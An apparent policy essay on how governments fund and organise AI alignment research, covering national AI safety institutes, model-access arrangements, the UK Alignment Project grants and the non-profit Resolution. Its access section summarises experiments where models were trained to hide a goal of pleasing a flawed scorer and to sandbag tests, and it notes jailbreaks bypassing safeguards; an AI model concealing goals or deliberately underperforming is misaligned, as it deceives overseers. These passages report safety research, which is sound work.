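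The Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) describes it as a "virtual institute", still in its pilot phase in June 2026. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, RAISE links existing facilities across Europe, and its core is a €107 million series of grant calls. The blueprint would cost roughly 300 times as much. Hoos and Irgens complain that nothing the Commission has announced resembles CERN, because none of it has a treaty or a single site. *The RAISE trilemma*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends a compromise, with a central hub for foundational research and a network of programmes around it.

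The size of RAISE may matter less than its purpose, which is largely to help scientists in other fields use AI. In February 2026 the European Commission also opened a competition to fund one project that will train a European frontier model (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). Alignment is not the main aim of either RAISE or this project. Even the Centre for Future Generations, which wants research on making AI trustworthy, requires the institution it proposes to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one". Governments find it easier to justify billions for industry than for alignment, so a laboratory that needs billions is likely to take on industrial goals.

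*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay from mid-2026, predicts that the politically realistic version of an international laboratory will be one more lab trying to catch up with the leading companies, with little benefit to safety. Europe's record so far supports this prediction. The essay instead recommends a treaty limiting dangerous AI, followed by an international inspectorate, arguing that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. This is a weaker argument against alignment research in general, because developers would still need a safe method to use.

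Governments could avoid some of these problems by starting smaller. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* argues that large-scale AI safety research is more likely to keep to its purpose if it grows out of existing groups than if it begins with a central facility. A few national institutes could buy a computing cluster together and let each team choose its own experiments, much as the ATLAS and CMS experiments share an accelerator at CERN. They could begin with models that anyone can download and later negotiate with companies for access to the most capable models.

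## What a national institute does and what it needs

Most governments that want to work on AI safety have set up their own institute rather than wait for a joint laboratory. These institutes differ more than their names suggest. The European Union's can fine a company that refuses to hand over a model, Britain's has to ask companies for access, and France's is mainly a way for four existing bodies to work together. How much staff, money and access an institute needs depends on the jobs its government gives it, and some of those jobs interfere with one another.

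### Five jobs that do not always mix

Besides alignment research and evaluation, an institute can advise ministers and the public and write standards, such as an agreed procedure for checking that an AI agent stays within its permissions. It can also enforce the law by making a company hand over a model, fix it or stop selling it.

UK AISI does all of these except enforcement. Its advice draws on its tests. In spring 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos was much better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before, and ministers passed this finding on in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. The institute's work on standards is newer. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

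Enforcement goes badly with voluntary access. Suppose that a company gains B from lending a model to an institute, because it gets expert testing for free. With probability r the testers find a breach of the law, which would cost the company F. If the institute is also the regulator, the company gains by lending the model only if

B > r × F

If sharing a model would bring a company £5 million in benefits but carry a 10 per cent chance of a breach costing £100 million, the expected loss is £10 million, and the company does better to keep the model in-house. The companies with the most to hide face the highest chance of a breach, so a regulator that relied on goodwill would mostly see the safest models.

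A government can address this by giving the regulator a legal right to access the model, or by keeping the testers separate from the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, proposes making UK AISI the regulator that enforces a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute has the expertise, but if Parliament gave it the power to punish companies and not to demand their models, it could learn less than it does now. The British government has preferred separation. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister said that existing regulators would draw on the institute's findings. This only partly removes the problem, because a company that expects those findings to reach a regulator has to be almost as careful with the institute as with the regulator.

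An institute that does both research and evaluation has some conflict of interest. If it invented a training method, it is a poor judge of whether the method works, and if it helps companies repair their safeguards, it has some incentive to report that they have improved. Separate teams and outside replication can address most of this conflict. Keeping the two together is also useful because testers find the failures that alignment researchers need to study.

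The American centre's roles are harder to combine. According to Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, the extra money that the government has requested for the centre would "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors. It would also pay for tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. These aims can conflict, because finding an American model dangerous could make it harder to sell abroad. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split up its functions in 1974.

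### Nine institutes

| Institute | Host | Legal powers over companies | Latest budget | Staff | Alignment's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Science and technology department | None | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | A minority, but with a team of its own |
| United States | NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department | None | $11 million in 2026, with $28 million requested for 2027 | Small, exact number unclear | Little |
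| European Union | European Commission | Can demand documents and models, and impose fines | Paid from the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, on all its tasks | Little |
| Canada | Industry department | None | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Unclear | Substantial, mostly through grants |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | Unclear | About 30 in 2025 | Little |
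| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | None | S$50 million for its host centre, from 2022 | Unclear | Some |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute | None of its own | Unclear | About 30 planned at its launch in 2024 | Little |
| France | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | None | None of its own at its launch in 2025 | Mostly on loan from its member bodies | Little |
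| Australia | Industry department | None | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Unclear | Little |

The figures for the smaller institutes come from government announcements and may be out of date. The last column is a rough judgement based on what each institute has said it works on, because institutes seldom publish their spending by subject. Their publications can also be hard to classify. In May and June 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which bears directly on alignment, and a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. The institute also measures how quickly models are improving at hacking, which has little to do with alignment.

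A government that copied the typical institute in this table would get a testing body. To get alignment research, it would have to ask for it and choose staff, funding and access arrangements that suit research.

### A new body or an old one

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government first set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which described itself as "a start-up inside government". Within months it had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and prepared a research programme. Sunak announced the permanent institute in November 2023.

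Other governments gave the job to an existing organisation. This is cheaper, since the organisation already has buildings, lawyers and a payroll, but it also has established ways of working. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has worked on measurement for more than a century, which prepares it very well for evaluation and standards but less well for research that may find nothing. Singapore put its institute in a university, where that kind of research is normal. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University sat on the steering committee for the research agenda that Casper and Mindermann (2026) drafted in *Singapore Consensus 2026*. France avoided creating a new legal body. Its institute's member organisations contribute specialists in computer security, measurement and computer science, but all of them have other work to do first.

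A new body for alignment research is probably worth creating only if the government intends to hire people its existing laboratories could not attract. If the staff would be the same either way, a university or research institute can start sooner.

### Close to ministers, or further away

UK AISI is part of a government department and has also been close to prime ministers. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Leung, was also an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. An institute in this position can warn the head of government quickly, but ministers can also easily redirect its work.

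In February 2025, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse of AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its alignment research did continue. But nobody outside the government had to approve these changes, and a later minister could drop alignment research in the same way.

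The White House is becoming more involved in running the American centre. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, had already invited two White House officials to help run it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October 2026 Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

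AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics worry that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. By then the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that decisions with major consequences for the public now go unexplained.

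Secrecy harms alignment research more than it harms national security testing. An agency that discovers how to get a model to design a weapon has good reason to tell almost nobody. But a method for making models less deceptive helps only if developers know about it, and other scientists need to see it to find its faults.

Britain has kept publishing. On 29 November 2026 the two directors of UK AISI sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter about the risks of AI, which was published the next day at his request. This suggests that he wanted the warning heard, but it doesn't show that the institute could have published the letter against his wishes. A law could give the institute that independence by giving its directors fixed terms and requiring the institute to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

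### Independence from the companies

Others besides Christiano have moved between government and the AI companies. Sunak, who announced the British institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the official advice on that appointment, notes that he had made many decisions affecting the AI sector, though his own dealings with the company were limited to one roundtable meeting. Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask the government how it had assessed the conflict of interest and what stops commercially valuable information from passing to the company.

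Governments want business as well as safety from the companies whose models their institutes test. The UK government announced in the same press release UK AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. This doesn't show that anyone softened a test, but it does mean that an institute's reputation depends on rules outsiders can check, such as a waiting period before testers join a company whose models they have tested, and a requirement to publish negative results.

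Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI should help British commercial AI testing firms become trusted suppliers to the government. They sensibly leave certification to the national accreditation service, so that the institute does not approve firms it has coached. They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

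### People and computers

An alignment researcher can earn far more at a company than in government. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is good pay for a British civil servant but modest for a frontier AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government. Interesting work, early access to models and the chance to advise ministers evidently make up for some of the difference in pay.

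These attractions depend on the institute being stable. In April 2026 the American centre's director lost the job within days of starting, according to AP. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November. A researcher with an offer from a company has little reason to choose an employer whose leadership and purpose may change before the first project is finished.

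An institute's need for computing power varies more than its need for people. Testing a company's model usually takes little of the institute's own computing power, because the company runs the model on its machines. For alignment experiments, the institute has to run and retrain models itself. Britain's main public resource for this is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that has about 5,400 advanced chips and that UK AISI shares with other researchers. It is ample for retraining the small models that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers used, and for studying the internals of much larger ones. It would not be enough to train a frontier model from scratch, but few alignment experiments require that.

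Security may be a tighter limit than the number of chips. A company is unlikely to let an institute hold a copy of its most valuable model unless the institute can protect it from foreign intelligence services. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposed a much stronger American centre with its own high-security computing facilities. The memo estimated that this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

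### Money this year, and the year after

The American centre has been operating on a small fraction of that. Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year, in wording that Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill* quotes, so the figure was a ceiling and not a guarantee. NIST's budget officials put it at $11 million. Several larger sums are under discussion:

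| Proposal | Annual amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's allocation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | Law |
| House science committee's bill | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Passed by the committee |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | Before Congress |
| Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus set-up | Think-tank proposal |

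The committee approved its bill unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and its chairman wanted a higher figure. Kratsios told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). So the centre has support from both parties and the White House. However, the administration's request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million, so the centre would have to grow while its parent agency's laboratory budget shrank.

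The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) gives the centre its own section near the front. The $100 million figure comes from a description of the draft by Tech Jack Solutions, a vendor. According to that description, the money would also be independent of annual appropriations. This is probably too hopeful, because an authorisation in the American system normally sets a spending limit, and Congress still has to vote for the money each year.

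Britain has more to spend. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for UK AISI, announced on 24 October 2026 ahead of the annual budget, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The £120 million is nearly two years of the institute's existing budget. It could roughly double the institute's annual spending or only help to maintain it, depending on how many years the money has to last. The government presented it as part of a package on cyber, biological and other threats, so it isn't specifically for alignment.

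A guaranteed budget matters more to alignment research than to testing. Testers can evaluate a new model within a single year's budget, but a research team may spend two years on an idea that fails. A manager who has to justify the budget every year will be tempted to fund work with quicker results. Canada's five-year commitment is small, but it suits alignment research better than a larger sum that might be cut next year.

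### Why asking questions is not enough

Model access means what outsiders are allowed to do with a model, from sending it questions to retraining it. Institutes often announce that they "have access" to a model without saying which kind, even though the kind of access determines what research they can do.

| What the institute gets | What it can try to find out |
|---|---|
| Permission to send questions and read the answers | Does the model misbehave in the situations that testers thought of? |
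| The same, but with safeguards off and the model's written reasoning visible | What does the model do when no filter steps in, and does its reasoning match its answers? |
| Permission to retrain the model | Is it hiding an ability, and does a proposed alignment method work on it? |
| The model's weights (its internal parameters) and its activity as it runs | Which computations produce the behaviour, and does the model track whether it is being tested? |
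| Training data, earlier versions and training code | Where did an unwanted goal come from, and would different training have prevented it? |

In the coin game, somebody who could only play new levels might discover that the program ignored the coin, but only if they thought of moving it. They could not see what the program was steering towards, or try a training method that might have taught it the right goal. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors with access only to inputs and outputs have to search blindly for failures, may mistake a superficial fix for a real one, and can do little to explain what they find.

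*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that supports this. The researchers trained a model to please a flawed scoring program without admitting that this was its goal. The program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams that could inspect the weights and training data found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

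Four teams are a very small sample, and the goal was planted deliberately. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams a good deal, and companies hardly ever show that data to outsiders. If anything, this makes the result more troubling for national institutes, because even an institute with a copy of the weights would have lacked some of what those teams used.

UK AISI and its partners ran a related exercise in 2025, published as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, for instance to appear less dangerous. One team trained five models, some of them to sandbag, and another team tried to identify those. Questions alone did not work, because a sandbagging model could imitate a weaker one. Looking inside the models seemed promising but was unreliable. Retraining worked best at recovering the missing ability, and one correct example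 of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Deeper access helps but does not guarantee an answer. Research on training methods still needs at least that much access, because testing a method requires training a model.

The American centre gets more access to models than ordinary customers do. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. This arrangement is right for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it falls some way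 short of what a team would need to find and remove an unwanted goal.

Companies have reasonable grounds for not offering more access. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and training data may reveal years of trade secrets. An institute can reduce the risk by having its researchers work on the company's premises, or by sending experiments to run on the company's machines and receiving only the results. Both arrangements slow the research and let the company see what the institute is looking for.

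Open-weight models avoid some of this, because no company or foreign government can take back a model that an institute has already downloaded. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that the best recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute without any special access can therefore do serious alignment research on models that were close to the frontier within the past year. However, developers of open models do not usually publish the training data, and such an institute cannot study a failure that first appears in the newest closed models until an open model catches up.

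### The White House asks companies to wait

Voluntary access also depends on governments other than the institute's own. On 9 September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* covered a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The Commerce Department had invited the head of that office, Cairncross, to help run America's own testing centre. A senior official said the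 government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this its policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is more dangerous the more people can use it, and a government may want to fix the flaws in its own systems before anyone else sees them. Earlier in the year, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But the request also kept a model from one of the few foreign bodies able to find dangerous faults in it, and that body belongs to one of America's closest intelligence partners.

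Anthropic appeared to comply. It said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company also said it was working with the American government to widen access as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models before release. It is less clear whether OpenAI withheld anything, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

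Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. Anthropic was already withholding a model in early September, so the institute must have waited longer than 17 days for at least one company's newest work. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express points out that he did not list the others.

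A gap of a few weeks in access to models matters most for evaluation before release, because late results may not arrive in time to affect the release. It would do less harm to a long research project on a model the institute already had. Planning suffers more, because an institute that may lose its main research material at a foreign government's request will hesitate to build a three-year programme around it, and researchers will hesitate to join one.

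### Access by law

The European Union can compel companies to cooperate instead of relying on their goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can require a company to produce documents. If these do not settle whether the company is obeying the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access through its normal interface or by other technical means, including source code where necessary. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

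These powers are much stronger than those of any other institute in the table. The Commission may demand a model to check compliance or investigate a serious risk, but not to test its scientists' ideas about training. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and largely exempts research and development before that point. The Commission would therefore have found it hard to inspect in advance the unreleased prototype behind most of the activity in the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably have had the same difficulty with Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

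A legal right to examine a model is also of little use without people who can do it. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but only some are technical specialists. Others are lawyers, economists and officials who promote the use of AI. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing, including tests for the risk of losing control of AI. Britain has an experienced team of testers but no legal right to test models.

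Some people in industry want Britain to acquire that right. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argues in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency, especially about the data that goes into models, a condition of operating in the country. This could give researchers some of the deeper access that voluntary agreements seldom include. But a company could respond by releasing its models in Britain later or not at all, and Britain is a smaller market to lose than the EU. If Washington had told the company not to share the model, it would have to disobey one government or the other.

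A government can require access to released models by law and still rely on voluntary access to unreleased ones. A company that has to submit its model eventually has less reason to refuse early testing, provided that the early testers do not pass evidence to the regulator. Britain would be better served by combining the two methods than by using either alone, but this would need legislation that the government has not yet passed.

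### Does UK AISI work?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, call UK AISI highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and note that several other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Inspect is perhaps the most solid of these achievements, because other people choose to use it and would stop if it were no good. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the institute's own department, and it is hard to know how many the companies would have found anyway.

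The evidence on safeguards is similar. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a newer model, a roughly 40-fold improvement. It also reports that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Needing several hours of expert work would seriously hinder a casual criminal but only slightly delay a hostile state.

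Critics first object that the institute lacks power. Taylor asks whether it is still fit for purpose, a question the September episode made more pressing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the institute but share the concern. They think it should depend less on testing models before release, and suggest that it lead research on neglected problems, such as how to verify what developers are doing and how to trace the actions of AI agents. Such research could make it easier to notice when alignment has failed, although it is not itself alignment research.

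Another criticism is that testing has no effect unless somebody acts on the results. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn wonders, in AP's report on the American centre, what government testing is for if the largest companies also hire their own outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays, or limit what that evaluator sees. It can also refuse to work with a state institute, but that would offend the government.

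The letter of 29 November is the best example of the institute influencing a government. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement, and that their capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. They stressed that they were highly uncertain about this. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda in 2027. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it reflects poorly on the prime minister that it took the letter and a cyberattack on a government department to get his attention. The institute had already been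 publishing its findings for years, and the attack may have influenced Burnham as much as the letter did.

The directors' assessment of alignment itself was bleak. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary, they added that there is no known way to ensure fully that models always act as their developers intend. After three years, the best-funded institute in the world was reporting that the central problem remains unsolved. This is a poor reason to call the institute a failure, since the companies have far more money and have not solved the problem either. But it is reasonable to ask whether an institute that spends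 most of its effort on measuring the problem should now spend more on looking for a solution.

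## Public grants for alignment research

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays for alignment research outside government, with partners from other governments, companies and foundations. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. By August it was telling applicants that a similar round that year was unlikely. UK AISI's chief scientist had by then founded a non-profit with more than four times the fund's money.

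### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The fund began with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, and the prospect of private investment for commercial ideas. The founding partners included Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the British agency ARIA.

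Universities, non-profits and companies could apply to the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out two stages. Applicants first sent in a short form, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. AISI then had one week to judge whether each idea was relevant, feasible and new, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team could do the work. Applicants who passed had four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the final versions.

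The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, so the average grant was about £450,000. UK AISI had originally promised decisions by mid-November 2025 but announced the winners three months later.

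These figures are some evidence against the view that alignment research is short of people rather than money. Assuming average-sized grants, the £12 million added after the launch paid for about 27 of the 60 projects, and UK AISI had enough proposals it considered good to spend it on. But a funder's approval is weak evidence that a proposal is good, and UK AISI rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage.

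The terms suit large institutions better than small ones. UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary while it waits, but a new non-profit may not be able to.

### Whose money it is

Computer Weekly's *International AI Alignment effort tackles unpredictability* described the first £15 million as government funding. The government's own announcement did not go that far, and listed companies and foundations among the backers. The official announcements do not break the total down by funder, so only part of it is possible to trace:

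| Part of the £27 million | Amount | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Private |
| Canada | C$1 million, roughly £0.5 million | Public |
| Everyone else | About £21 million | Both, in unknown proportions |

The public share could therefore be anything up to about four-fifths. "Everyone else" includes UK AISI, ARIA, UK Research and Innovation (the main British research funder) and the Australian government's institute, but also Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS and several philanthropies. The total may or may not include the AWS computing credits.

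The Government of Canada (2025) provides Canada's contribution through CIFAR, a research organisation, and the money appears to stay in Canada. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will each receive up to C$165,000 a year under the country's own research programme. If all four received the maximum, C$1 million would last about 18 months. The Alignment Project is thus partly a set of national grants under one name. This makes it easier for a finance minister to agree to join, since the money supports local researchers while other countries can still use what they publish.

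### What the grants pay for

*Our priority research areas*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. Some projects instead study how to stop a system that may be misaligned from doing harm, which is useful while nobody can be sure that training has worked. AISI wanted ideas from fields that had rarely studied alignment, and the grantees include economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

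The project closest to the coin game comes from Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. They ask whether developers can predict which of several possible solutions a model will learn. Training is a little like a ball rolling through a hilly landscape, where each position is one setting of the model's parameters and lower ground means a better score. With ordinary methods, friction eventually stops the ball in a valley, and it is hard to predict which one. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" could be two equally deep valleys.

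Silverstein and a colleague developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball has no friction and so keeps moving. Under suitable conditions, the share of time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. The team will test the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. Even if the mathematics holds up, somebody still has to work out which valley corresponds to the right goal.

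LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing what it calls Scientist AI to find out whether a capable system can be useful without pursuing goals of its own. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people. The system also tracks where its information came from and how reliable each source is. However, the written exchange may leave out what determined an answer, and a customer could connect even a harmless predictor to a program that acts on its predictions.

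Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested people behave well. An auction, for example, can be set up so that bidders gain nothing by lying about what an item is worth to them. The economists want similar rules for AI systems, and are also studying the option of controlling what a system remembers. A company cannot make an employee forget a negotiation, but it could put an AI system through the same negotiation a thousand times without letting it remember the earlier ones. The theory will help only to the extent that AI systems respond to incentives in ways economists can model.

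These grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the projects by their results. The fund does add to the work of companies and government institutes, because a company would have little commercial reason to pay for any of the three projects, and the professors probably would not have joined a government institute.

### Why there was no second round

When the UK government announced the winners in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By 13 August, *The Alignment Project*, published by the AI Security Institute, carried a notice that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason and did not name a replacement.

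One possible reason is that the money had run out. In February the government said £27 million was available and another round would follow, but according to the August page, the first round had already awarded more than that. A second round would then have needed new contributions.

The fund had also lost the people who ran it. In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and other members of its alignment team founded the non-profit Resolution. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would stay on as an adviser. Neither he nor UK AISI has linked the departures to the missing round, but without those staff the institute would have found it hard to assess several hundred more proposals that summer.

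UK AISI's other grants are not a close substitute for alignment funding. AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI, and an earlier scheme that chose 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals and energy grids. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without the grant, a rule that an alignment fund could copy to reduce the displacement of private money.

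### Other public schemes

ARIA has set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to have an AI system produce a plan, such as a schedule for a power grid, together with a mathematical proof that the plan meets stated safety requirements. A simpler program that people trust can then check the proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in formal verification and in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The approach could work well where engineers can write down what "safe" means, but that is much harder to do for a general-purpose assistant.

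The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy, and announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The programme covered machine learning safety in general, not just alignment. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme specifically on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but did not specify a budget. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Britain announced its fund a week later.

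Canada pays for alignment work from its AI safety institute's five-year budget. The country's first ten AI safety grants came in June 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*).

The results of these schemes are harder to compare than their budgets, because funders mostly announce how many projects they chose and what these will cost, and a successful alignment method might take years to reach a company's training process. Funders could learn more by following up on each project two or three years later and publishing which ideas failed.

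### Resolution and Nvidia

In July 2026 Resolution received a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, this is about £119 million, almost exactly what the British government promised UK AISI that October. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is certain and that the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project, which had 800 applicants to consider rather than one, took nearly seven months from its launch to its first announced grants.

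Resolution's founders come from UK AISI and Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how models' abilities and behaviour form during training. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mainly in Berkeley. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want to have reasons to expect that it will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

One of their subjects is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides who is right. Theorists try to prove that, under certain assumptions, honest argument is the winning strategy. Such a proof would be of little use if real training never led the systems to that strategy, so Resolution wants debate specialists to work in the same building as specialists in how models learn. It also plans to use AI agents heavily for mathematics and experiments. The founders admit that every one of their approaches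 could fail and that automation may not work in time.

This move took some of the British government's expertise to California. That expertise was the most convincing national return on this spending, so Britain has lost something even if the research succeeds. British developers will still be able to use Resolution's methods, because it intends to publish openly by default. Resolution also says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities. A government can do little to prevent such departures except make its own jobs attractive enough to the next group of researchers.

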